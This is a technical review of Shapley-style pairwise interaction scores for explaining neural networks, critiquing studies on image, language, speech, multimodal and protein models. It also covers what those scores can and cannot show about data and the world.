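An effect involving eleven inputs has 55 pairs, so the pairwise indices add up to 5.5 times the effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this inflation and regard it as a reason to prefer their own index, Shapley–Taylor. In their example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, each pair gets c/3 from Shapley–Taylor but c/2 from the pairwise index. They also report that the SHAP correction leaves main effects of 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, but the main effect turns negative when c exceeds 6 rather than 3.

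The indices also differ in how they weight contexts. When pairs are the highest order, the first three methods in the table all average the same pair differences, but with different weights. The pairwise index weights every context size equally, Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, and Faith-Shap gives more weight to medium-sized ones. In an image of 196 patches, the context with every other patch present gets 1/195 of the weight in the pairwise index and 1/19,110 in Shapley–Taylor. Shapley–Taylor is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting two patches from the complete image.

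*Faith-Shap* illustrates the disagreement with eleven people doing a job that needs at least two. One person alone produces nothing. A group of s people, where s is at least two, produces s units minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't get along. The pair difference is +1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +0.1, the pairwise index gives 0, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The paper treats −0.1 as the natural answer, which is right when the group already has at least two other people, but +1.9 matters most when starting with nobody.

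The pairwise index is the right choice for finding how one input's presence changes another's Shapley value, because it is defined as that change. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for predicting masked outputs from a short list of terms, although its terms can change whenever the highest order changes. Shapley–Taylor suits questions about building up from a fully masked input.

The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is its speed on networks with many inputs. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampling version of the pairwise index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each. In their simulated tests, Integrated Hessians found the important pairs about as well as the pairwise index and Shapley–Taylor did. However, it assigns half of a pure two-input product to the main effects, so the sizes of its scores are not comparable with those of the other indices. It also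 needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks because these are piecewise linear. To get around this, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training, so strictly speaking, the scores describe the smoothed network.

### The argument against signed pair scores

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use three-way exclusive-or to argue that a signed number is the wrong way to describe how inputs cooperate. They prove that "faithful" indices (Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order k-SII) return zero for every pair, so the effect doesn't appear in the pair scores. "Projective" indices, including the pairwise index and k-SII with k = 2, return ±1/4, which makes the effect look like three separate pair effects.

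The values for the second group match the hand calculation. The zeros for the first group are correct only if the highest order is at least three. If the highest order is two, Shapley–Taylor gives ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives ±1/4. In the theorem, only k-SII has a condition on order. The general claim in the paper's appendix, that faithful pair scores depend only on the pair's own Möbius term, is false at order two.

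It can also fail at order three for two of the indices. In a four-way exclusive-or with an output of 1, the only joint effect is a four-input term of 1/2. With triples as the highest order, k-SII gives each pair −1/12, Faith-Shap gives −1/10, and Shapley–Taylor gives 0.

Aghilar and colleagues limit the theorem to this example and say it is "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same problem wherever every effect involves three or more inputs. The mixing is more common than that, because in the Möbius form any term with three or more inputs enters the pairwise indices. When real pair effects are also present, the mixing still occurs but is harder to notice.

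#### A profile of unique, redundant and synergistic gains

In place of a signed score, Aghilar and colleagues give each input three numbers. They measure an input's gain in a context as the reduction in the network's loss when the input joins, and define:

- U (unique): the smallest gain in any context
- R (redundant): the gain with everything else masked, minus the smallest gain
- S (synergistic): the largest gain in any context, minus the gain with everything else masked

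For the exclusive-or of three inputs with squared error, the expected loss is 1/2 until all three are present, when it falls to 0. Adding an input therefore reduces the loss by 1/2 if the other two are already present, and by 0 otherwise. Each input's profile is U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1/2, which correctly shows that the input helps only in combination.

Part of this improvement comes from using the loss. The pairwise index computed on the reduction in loss is +1/4 for all eight examples, so its sign no longer changes. The index still spreads the three-input effect over the pairs.

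The profile's R covers both redundancy and gating. If an input gains 1 alone and 0 when j is present, R is 1 whether j replaces the input's effect or blocks it. R can also miss redundancy between two inputs that appears only when others are present. In the game of a, b and c, if we treat the outputs as gains, input a gains 1 alone, 3 with b, 1 with c and 2 with both, so its profile is U = 1, R = 0 and S = 2. R misses the drop from 3 to 2 when c joins b because it compares only with the gain alone.

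For pairs, the paper reports the largest positive pair difference in any context as synergy and the size of the largest negative one as redundancy, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. In the earlier spam filter, where the index was 0, both numbers would be 1. But both are extremes, so a single unusual context can determine either one.

#### Tests on synthetic data

The researchers trained small networks on data with known structure, using five random seeds, and estimated the profiles by sampling masked inputs. Their first measure, the conflation ratio, is the sum of the sizes of the unique, redundant and synergistic scores, divided by the size of the pair score. For three-way exclusive-or, the ratio was about 411 for both the pairwise index and Faith-Shap, and 320 for Shapley–Taylor.

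These figures are hard to interpret. In the exact game, the pair's synergy is 1/2 and its index is 1/4, so the ratio should be 2. The paper does not explain the gap. Averaging signed scores over examples would produce a gap, since +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, but that would be a fault of the averaging. The pairwise index and Faith-Shap also have nearly the same ratio, even though the theorem puts them in opposite groups. This suggests that the experiment used pairs as the highest order, where the two scores coincide for this game.

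A second test used eight inputs: a redundant pair, a pair that works only together, one input that works alone, and a triple that works only together. The table shows how strongly the estimates correlated with the true roles.

| Score | Correlation with the true roles |
|---|---|
| Unique, single inputs | 0.98 |
| Synergistic, single inputs | 0.85 |
| Synergistic, pairs | 0.91 |
| Redundant, pairs | 0.26 |
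| Redundant, single inputs | 0.19 |

The method found inputs that work alone and pairs that work together, but it mostly failed to recover redundancy. This weak result matters more than the large ratios because the main complaint about signed scores is that they mix up these roles.

#### Chest X-rays

In the second experiment, the researchers explained a network that reads chest X-rays, using 880 images in which people had boxed the diseased area. They divided each image into 196 patches and compared their heat maps with those of other methods. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring spot falls inside the box. The deletion score tracks the network's output as the analyst removes patches, starting with the most important, so lower is better.

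| Method | Deletion score | Pointing game | Overlap with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghilar and colleagues | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.335 | 0.114 |
| Random map | 0.309 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| Plain gradient | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.145 |
| GradCAM | 0.332 | 0.268 | 0.142 |

The paper stresses the comparison with GradCAM, a popular method for image networks, and reports a clear improvement in deletion and no significant difference in pointing. But GradCAM did worse than a random map on deletion. The new method's lead there was 0.063 over GradCAM but 0.025 over the best alternative, and the plain gradient was far better than the new method at pointing. None of these measures tests whether the method separates redundant patches from synergistic ones.

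#### Attention heads in GPT-2

In the third experiment, the players were attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention heads move information between words. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. The output was the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. The researchers chose ten heads that earlier research had identified as involved in this task. They ran all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked heads, replacing the output of each masked head with its average.

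The clearest synergy was between induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads, which stop later heads from copying it. The four pairings of these heads averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. A duplicate-token head and an induction head, which both detect repetition, had a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226. Both results fit the heads' known roles.

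Other results fit less well. The paper predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and reports that they were, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy. Among the name-mover heads, which copy the correct name, synergy averaged 0.272 and redundancy 0.165. Among the S-inhibition heads, the averages were 0.200 and 0.039.

When the researchers included 26 heads, redundancy became slightly greater than synergy in both groups (0.236 against 0.203, and 0.158 against 0.148). The label for a pair of heads can therefore depend on which other heads count as players, just as pair scores for an image depend on how the analyst divides it.

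### Reporting the missing triple

A defender of signed scores can reply that the problem is stopping at pairs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes a sequence of explanations, the k-SII family, that starts with Shapley values and continues with SHAP interaction values. It ends with the Möbius terms, one for every group of inputs. For the exclusive-or of three inputs, the Möbius term is 1/2 for the triple and zero for every pair.

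Aghilar and colleagues tested three methods that score larger groups and found that these also had high conflation ratios. They conclude that adding orders doesn't help as long as each group gets only one number. This conclusion doesn't hold for the full list of Möbius terms, which together determine v(S) for every S and so contain all the information from the masked runs. If the analyst computes the terms on the loss, she can derive the U, R and S profile from them exactly, even though each term is a single number.

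The practical objection is stronger, because an image of 196 patches has 1,235,780 triples, too many for anyone to read. If the analysis stops at triples, the same problem also arises with effects of four inputs, as the four-way example showed. An analyst therefore needs to know how much a short list leaves out.

### Measuring what pairs leave out

The pairs-only description predicts the output for any masked input. Start with the output when everything is masked, then add the single terms and pair terms whose members are all present. Comparing these predictions with the network's actual outputs gives a fidelity test:

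1. Compute the single and pair terms with a method whose terms add up to the output, such as SHAP interaction values or Faith-Shap. Shapley values plus raw pairwise indices count some effects twice.
2. Draw new masked inputs that played no part in step 1, with every size equally likely.
3. Run the network on them and compute the mean squared error of the predictions.
4. Compare this error with the variance of the outputs, and with the error from Shapley values alone.

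This error is different from the estimation error in most benchmarks, because even exact indices can describe the network badly.

For three-way exclusive-or, we can check all eight sets of inputs, weighting them equally. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average output.

| Description | Largest error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values alone | 1/3 | −0.90 |
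| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 1/6 | 0.62 |
| SHAP interaction values or Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 1/12 | 0.81 |
| Best possible single and pair terms | 1/16 | 0.86 |

The fit has an R² of 0.81 even though the game has no pair effects, because with only three inputs the pair terms can approximate the three-way effect fairly well. A high R² therefore shows that the list reproduces the outputs, but not that any pair acts without the other inputs. To check a particular pair, the analyst can compare its pair difference when all other inputs are masked and when they are all present. In this game, the two values are 0 and 1/2.

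Larger effects are easier to detect. In a ten-way exclusive-or with a full output of 1, the true output with any four inputs present is 1/2. SHAP interaction values predict 1/2 + 4 × (−1/5) + 6 × 1/18, or about 0.03, an error almost as large as the whole effect.

The last row of the table comes from an ordinary regression on the outputs, which helps separate two causes of a high error. If the regression also predicts badly, no list of single and pair terms can describe the network well, and the analyst needs terms for larger groups of inputs. If the regression predicts much better than the chosen index, a different index may be enough. The weights matter in both cases, because a fit that gives most weight to half-masked inputs can be poor near the complete example.

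### Networks with explicit interaction terms

Another option is to build a network whose larger effects are known in advance. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, each of which receives only one input. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study a more general version in which each small network receives a chosen group of inputs:

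F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

If no group has more than two members and the analyst masks with a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, the score F has no Möbius terms beyond pairs. The pair difference of i and j is then the same in every context, so there are no differing values for the pairwise index to mix or cancel. This holds for the raw score but can fail for a probability computed from it. The analyst should still compute the index instead of reading off the component f_ij, because training can move part of a single-input effect into f_ij, and the pair difference removes that part.

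Some questions remain hard to answer even when a model's interaction terms are explicit. Refaeli and colleagues look for the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the predicted class the same however the other inputs vary within a set range. When every component has one input, the number of calls to a verification program grows only linearly with the size of the problem. They prove that once components can share inputs, the problem can be as hard as for an unrestricted network, even if each component is limited to a small fixed number of inputs.

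Suppose, for example, that two components both use x₂, which can be 0 or 1. One outputs −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, and the other outputs 3 and −2. Their sum is 1 in both cases, so the prediction stays positive whichever value x₂ takes. A method that finds each component's minimum separately and adds them would get −2 − 2 = −4 and wrongly conclude that x₂ can change the prediction.

One way around this is to accept the cautious answer, which can include more inputs than necessary but never gives a false guarantee. The other is to restrict the model so that overlapping groups merge into small separate blocks, and then find the true minimum. On each of nine tabular datasets, the second method gave smaller explanations on average than two greedy searches. On the HELOC credit dataset, its explanations contained 21% of the inputs, compared with 55% and 62% for the greedy searches.

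They also measured how much accuracy larger groups add. On bicycle-rental data, accuracy was 91.63% with groups of up to two inputs, 91.80% with up to three and 92.95% with up to four. The permitted block size grew at the same time, so group size may not account for all of the gain. Pairs were nearly enough for this dataset, but an unrestricted network trained on the same data could rely on larger groups. Finding out whether it does would require testing that network.

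## What pair scores have been used to show about trained networks

A pair score describes one network. Researchers often want to conclude something about the training data, or about the world behind the data, and that takes more evidence. There are three separate claims:

- the model combines the two inputs;
- the data contain an interaction between them;
- the two things interact in the world.

Suppose two drugs each raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points and together raise it by 20, so they do not interact. A hospital gives both drugs only to its sickest patients, whose chance of recovery without treatment is 15 points lower than other patients'. In its records, the recovery rate is 50% with neither drug, 60% with either one alone and 55% with both. The pair difference in the records is 55 − 60 − 60 + 50 = −15 points.

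A network that fits these four rates has the same interaction of −15 points, with "no drug" as the baseline. A network that can only add effects has an interaction of 0. The negative score is correct for the first network and for the records, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the drugs work against each other.

The design of a study determines which claim it can support:

| Design | What it can support |
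|---|---|
| Masked runs of one network | This network combines the inputs, under the chosen output and masking |
| Comparing scores with labels for grammar or objects | Pairs with a certain label tend to get larger scores |
| Changing the training and measuring again | The change affects how strongly the network combines inputs |
| Training on data from a known rule | The method can find the rule's interactions in a network that learned them |
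| Comparing predictions with and without pair terms on new data | The data contain interactions |
| Changing each thing separately and both together in an experiment | The two things interact in the world |

### Dropout and overfitting

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's internal units at each step to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that dropout works by weakening interactions. They treated internal units as the players and masked a unit by setting it to 0.

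The argument starts from I_s(i,j), the average pair difference over contexts of size s. In terms of Möbius terms, it is

I_s(i,j) = Σ C(s,q) × J_q, with q running from 0 to s

Here J_q is the average Möbius term of i, j and q other units, and C(s,q) is the number of ways to choose q units from the s units in the context. If dropout leaves only r of those units, C(r,q) replaces C(s,q). The q = 0 part of the sum stays the same, and the other parts shrink more as q increases. When five of ten units remain, the q = 1 part falls to 50% of its original size and the q = 3 part to 8%.

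Removing units from the context is certain to shrink the sum only if its parts have the same sign, and Zhang and colleagues assume that most of them do. If J₀ = 1, J₁ = −0.1 and the rest are 0, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 with ten units in the context and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with five, so removing units makes the interaction stronger.

The study's own measurements count against the assumption that all the parts have the same sign. If the parts did, I_s would grow with context size, because C(s,q) does. But in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the researchers found the strongest interactions in small contexts. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021), from the same research group, started from the opposite premise in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. They designed a score for groups of words because positive and negative interactions within a group can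 cancel.

The formula also describes removing units from a fixed network, whereas dropout changes what the network learns, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The researchers trained AlexNet and three VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with and without dropout, and found that dropout lowered interaction strength, measured as the average absolute value of I(i,j) over sampled pairs and images.

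Averaging absolute values tends to overstate interaction strength when the indices are estimates. If a pair's true index is 0 and its standard error is σ, the absolute value of the estimate averages about 0.8σ. A network whose pair differences vary more between contexts will therefore seem to have stronger interactions, even if its true indices are no larger.

To connect interactions with overfitting, Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained the networks until the training loss was almost zero. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them, so these images served as the overfitted samples. Their interactions were stronger on all three datasets:

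| Data | Ordinary images | Mislabeled images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00217 | 0.00364 | +68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (objects) | 0.00257 | 0.00289 | +12% |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.00646 | 0.0117 | +81% |

The researchers divided each image's strength by a measure of how far apart the network's class scores were for that image. If the scores were closer together for mislabeled images, this division alone would raise those images' figures. Memorizing a wrong label is also an extreme case of overfitting, so the comparison may not carry over to milder cases.

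Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty on interactions to the training loss. Computing every index during training would take too long, so the penalty squares the pair difference between two random groups of units, each containing 5% of a layer. Because it squares the difference in each context separately, it also penalizes interactions that would cancel in the index. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the networks.

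| Network and data | Neither method | Dropout | Penalty, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| VGG-19, Tiny-ImageNet | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 48.8 | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 92.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, because its column shows the best result from several penalty weights, while dropout was tested at a single rate of 0.5. The researchers also used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet training images, to make overfitting more visible. The penalty clearly helped under those conditions, but this does not show that dropout helps for the same reason. Dropout weakened interactions in VGG-11 in the earlier comparison, yet it lowered that network's accuracy in this one.

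Later evidence suggests that the context of an interaction matters as well as its strength. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, suppressing pair effects reduced overfitting only when the effects were in large contexts, so weaker interactions do not always mean less overfitting. The dropout results are also based only on the size of the scores, so they don't show whether the units cooperated or conflicted.

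### Negation and question answering

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed Shapley–Taylor scores for a network that rates film reviews, and used their signs. They looked through 100 test sentences and published five pairs they found interesting. Each score is a share of the total change in output between the fully masked sentence and the full one.

The negation in "won't be disappointed" scored +0.778. The pair "both" and "inspiring" scored +0.1, which the researchers describe as intensification. The pair "a" and "crisp" scored +0.48 in a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", although "a" has almost no effect alone. The researchers suggest that the network gives "crisp" more weight because it comes at the start of the review.

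The scores are shares of the total change, so their signs depend on the direction of that change. If a review's score falls as words are unmasked, a positive share means that the pair lowers the output. Even when the direction is clear, +0.778 fits several relationships. "Disappointed" may lower the score alone but raise it after "won't", which would be a reversal. Two redundant negative words, like "dull" and "boring", would also give a positive score. The published table omits the separate effects that would distinguish these cases, so the example is convincing mainly because readers already know how "won't" changes the meaning of "disappointed".

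The paper uses inconsistent terms for signs. In one review, a pair scores −0.224 while the separate effects have the opposite sign, and the researchers call this "complementarity". They find the same pattern of opposite signs in a random forest that predicts house prices, but there they call the inputs "substitutes". They think the house-price pattern arises because the columns are correlated, though the scores don't establish this.

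Five chosen examples show that this network combines certain words in certain sentences, but not that it has learned negation, since the paper does not report how many negated sentences had the expected interaction. The search also tested pairs only among a few influential words picked out by Integrated Gradients, so it could miss a word whose positive and negative effects cancel in its single score. A stronger test would use many matched sets of four phrases, such as "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", and count how often the four outputs show a reversal.

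The same paper examined QANet, a network that answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a paragraph. Earlier analyses had tested whether such networks ignore important question words. Pair scores can also show which paragraph words a question word connects with. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" interacted with the same phrase in the paragraph.

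This claim is about where the strong interactions are, so it depends more on their size than their sign. Two sensible matches do not show how often the network finds the right words, or whether its answer depends on them. An analyst could test this dependence by replacing "percent" in the paragraph and checking whether the answer changes.

### Syntax, idioms and speech sounds

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, looked for patterns across many sentences instead of picking out examples. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token of a text, and BERT, which fills in missing tokens. Each network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so each pair of input tokens has thousands of interaction scores, one per possible prediction. The researchers combined each pair's scores into one number by taking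 their norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

The norm discards the sign. Suppose two words have an interaction of +0.3 on the probability of "river" and −0.3 on that of "money". The norm is √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42, and it stays 0.42 if the signs are swapped. The pair has no overall sign anyway, because its interactions on the probabilities add up to 0 across the vocabulary. The study can show how strongly two tokens interact, but not whether they cooperate or conflict.

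Tokens interacted more when they were close together and when they were close to the predicted token. To separate the effect of grammar from that of position, the researchers compared only pairs at equal distances in the text. They measured grammatical distance as the number of links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's structure, so "red" and "car" in "red car" are one link apart.

In GPT-2, grammatically closer words interacted slightly more strongly. All the significant correlations between grammatical distance and interaction strength were negative, from −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to +0.04. The paper calls the GPT-2 relationship strong, but a correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so the consistent direction of the correlations is better evidence of a relationship than their size.

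The difference between the two networks is less certain. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported the reverse, that grammar mattered more in BERT than in GPT-2. The versions differ in set-up; for example, one cut sentences off at 50 tokens and the other at 20. Because the result reverses between versions, it is weak support for any general claim about the two kinds of network.

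Some of the measured interaction strength may also come from converting logits to probabilities. This conversion creates interactions that are usually larger when each input matters more. Tokens near the predicted one probably matter more, so the conversion could explain part of the effect of distance. Repeating the analysis on logits would test this.

The results on idioms are better controlled. Tokens within a fixed expression interacted more than other tokens the same distance apart. Words also interacted more in expressions such as "close call", where they lose their usual meaning, than in expressions such as "near miss", where they keep it. The words in both kinds of expression often occur together, so frequent co-occurrence alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

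For speech, the researchers tested Wav2Vec 2.0, a network trained on 960 hours of English audio, on about 20 minutes of recordings from volunteers. They replaced masked sounds with silence. A vowel's sound depends heavily on the consonants around it, so they expected stronger interactions where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet, and they found this pattern. Consonants that speakers produce with a more open mouth, such as the first sound in "universe", also tended to interact more with their neighbours, though with exceptions.

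Singhvi and colleagues found that interaction strength partly follows known features of language, but they acknowledge that these results are correlations from fairly small models. To show that a network relies on those interactions when it makes predictions, researchers would have to disrupt them and measure the effect.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a pair score more directly if they know which inputs a network should combine. They can generate the training data from a known rule, as Oh did with simple formulas. Jumelet and Zuidema did this for language in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023). They trained networks to classify strings from artificial grammars until the networks made no mistakes, then tested whether several interaction methods could recover the grammatical rules. Some methods could, but only in specific configurations.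 A network with perfect accuracy has probably learned the rules, although it might have found another procedure that gives the same answers. Studies of individual components can also check scores against earlier findings, as with the GPT-2 attention heads whose roles researchers already knew.

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) used a pointing test for networks that match images with captions. They put four labeled images into a grid, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and gave the network a caption that named one or more of the objects. A good interaction method should connect "koala" with the patches that show the koala. The score is the share of total interaction that falls on correct word–image pairs, and a random method gets 0.25.

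The paper's method extends heat maps that show how much each image patch matters. It recomputes the heat map with different caption words masked, then uses Shapley values to measure how much each word contributes to each patch's importance. The table compares this method with an ordinary heat map and two earlier interaction methods.

| Method | CLIP, 1 object | CLIP, 4 objects | MetaCLIP-2, 1 object | MetaCLIP-2, 4 objects |
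|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heat map | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Same heat map, extended to pairs | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP (weighted Banzhaf interactions) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| exCLIP (gradients) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With four objects, the ordinary heat map does no better than chance because it cannot show which word goes with which patch. The other methods' high scores are good evidence that these networks connect words with the right parts of an image. A low score would be harder to interpret, since either the method or the network could have failed.

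The test measures where interactions fall and includes no pairs known to conflict, so it cannot validate how *MultiSHAP* uses signs to label a patch and a word "suppressive". The *MultiSHAP* formula also includes an extra factor of 1/2, which makes its scores half the size of the pairwise index.

Baniecki and colleagues also tested the language model Gemma 3 on prompts in which people had marked two to four interacting pairs of words. Their method found more of the marked pairs than single-word scores did. They call this test a qualitative showcase. The marks show which words people expect to interact, but the model could process the prompt differently.

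Another approach is to change the training and see whether the interactions change too. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds an objective that rewards a network for using information available only by combining types of input, such as speech and video. InterSHAP measures the percentage of the network's output behaviour that comes from interactions between input types. With the new objective, it rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC, a hospital dataset.

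The paper gives spreads of about 2 points for the humour figures and about 1 point for the hospital figures. If these are standard deviations over 15 training runs, the humour increase is about two standard errors and the hospital increase is about three. On two smaller datasets, with 686 and 138 examples, the scores were too noisy to compare. The design supports the claim that the objective makes a network rely more on interactions, but it does not show that the extra interactions reflect something real in the data.

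The paper also calls the added interactions complementary, but an unsigned percentage cannot establish that. According to *MSCR* (2026), which uses the dataset-wide version of InterSHAP, that version averages each pair's index over all examples and then takes the absolute value, so opposite signs in different examples cancel.

Exclusive-or with two inputs is the clearest case of opposite signs cancelling in an average. If an analyst replaces masked inputs at random, the index is +1/2 when the inputs differ and −1/2 when they match. If both cases are equally common, the average is 0, although the output depends entirely on the interaction. An increase in the dataset-wide score could therefore mean that the signs have become more consistent across examples while the interactions are no stronger. Taking absolute values before averaging would avoid the cancellation, but noise would then bias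 the average upward.

### Comparing models with laboratory measurements

Protein researchers can test the claim about the world directly. They can measure a protein with each of two mutations alone, with both and with neither, and compute the pair difference from the results. Biologists call a nonzero difference epistasis.

Terms for interactions between mutations have the same problem as those for networks, because interactions with the same sign can have opposite names. According to *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025), two beneficial mutations are antagonistic if they help less together than expected, while two harmful mutations are synergistic if they do more damage together than expected. The pair difference is negative in both cases.

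A model can predict measurements comparatively well without containing any interactions. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents VenusREM2, which scores a protein variant by adding up a separate score for each mutation, so its pair differences are always 0. It still outperformed the official comparison models in every category of ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory datasets, including the category for variants with five or more mutations. Because the formula cannot produce any other value, the zeros are not evidence that mutations act independently.

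A laboratory assay cannot detect activity below a certain level, and this limit can create or hide interactions in the same way as the flat ends of a probability curve.

Networks can also learn directly from laboratory measurements. In *Beyond Tokens* (2026), nonlinear networks recovered measured single effects and pair interactions substantially better than a linear model did. This is evidence that the measurements contain pair structure a network can learn. Recovery was weaker and more variable for effects of three and four mutations, and the differences between network designs for those effects were not statistically significant.

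*Reasoning in the loop* (2026), a study of antibody design, treats mutations as players and uses a laboratory measurement, rather than a network's output, as v(S). It fits models with and without pair terms and chooses between them with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra terms. The criterion selected the model without pair terms for all three measurements, which were how strongly the antibody binds (58 data points), the temperature at which it aggregates (58), and how quickly it releases its target (14). This result means that the data did not justify adding pair terms. With so few data points, moderate interactions could easily have gone undetected.
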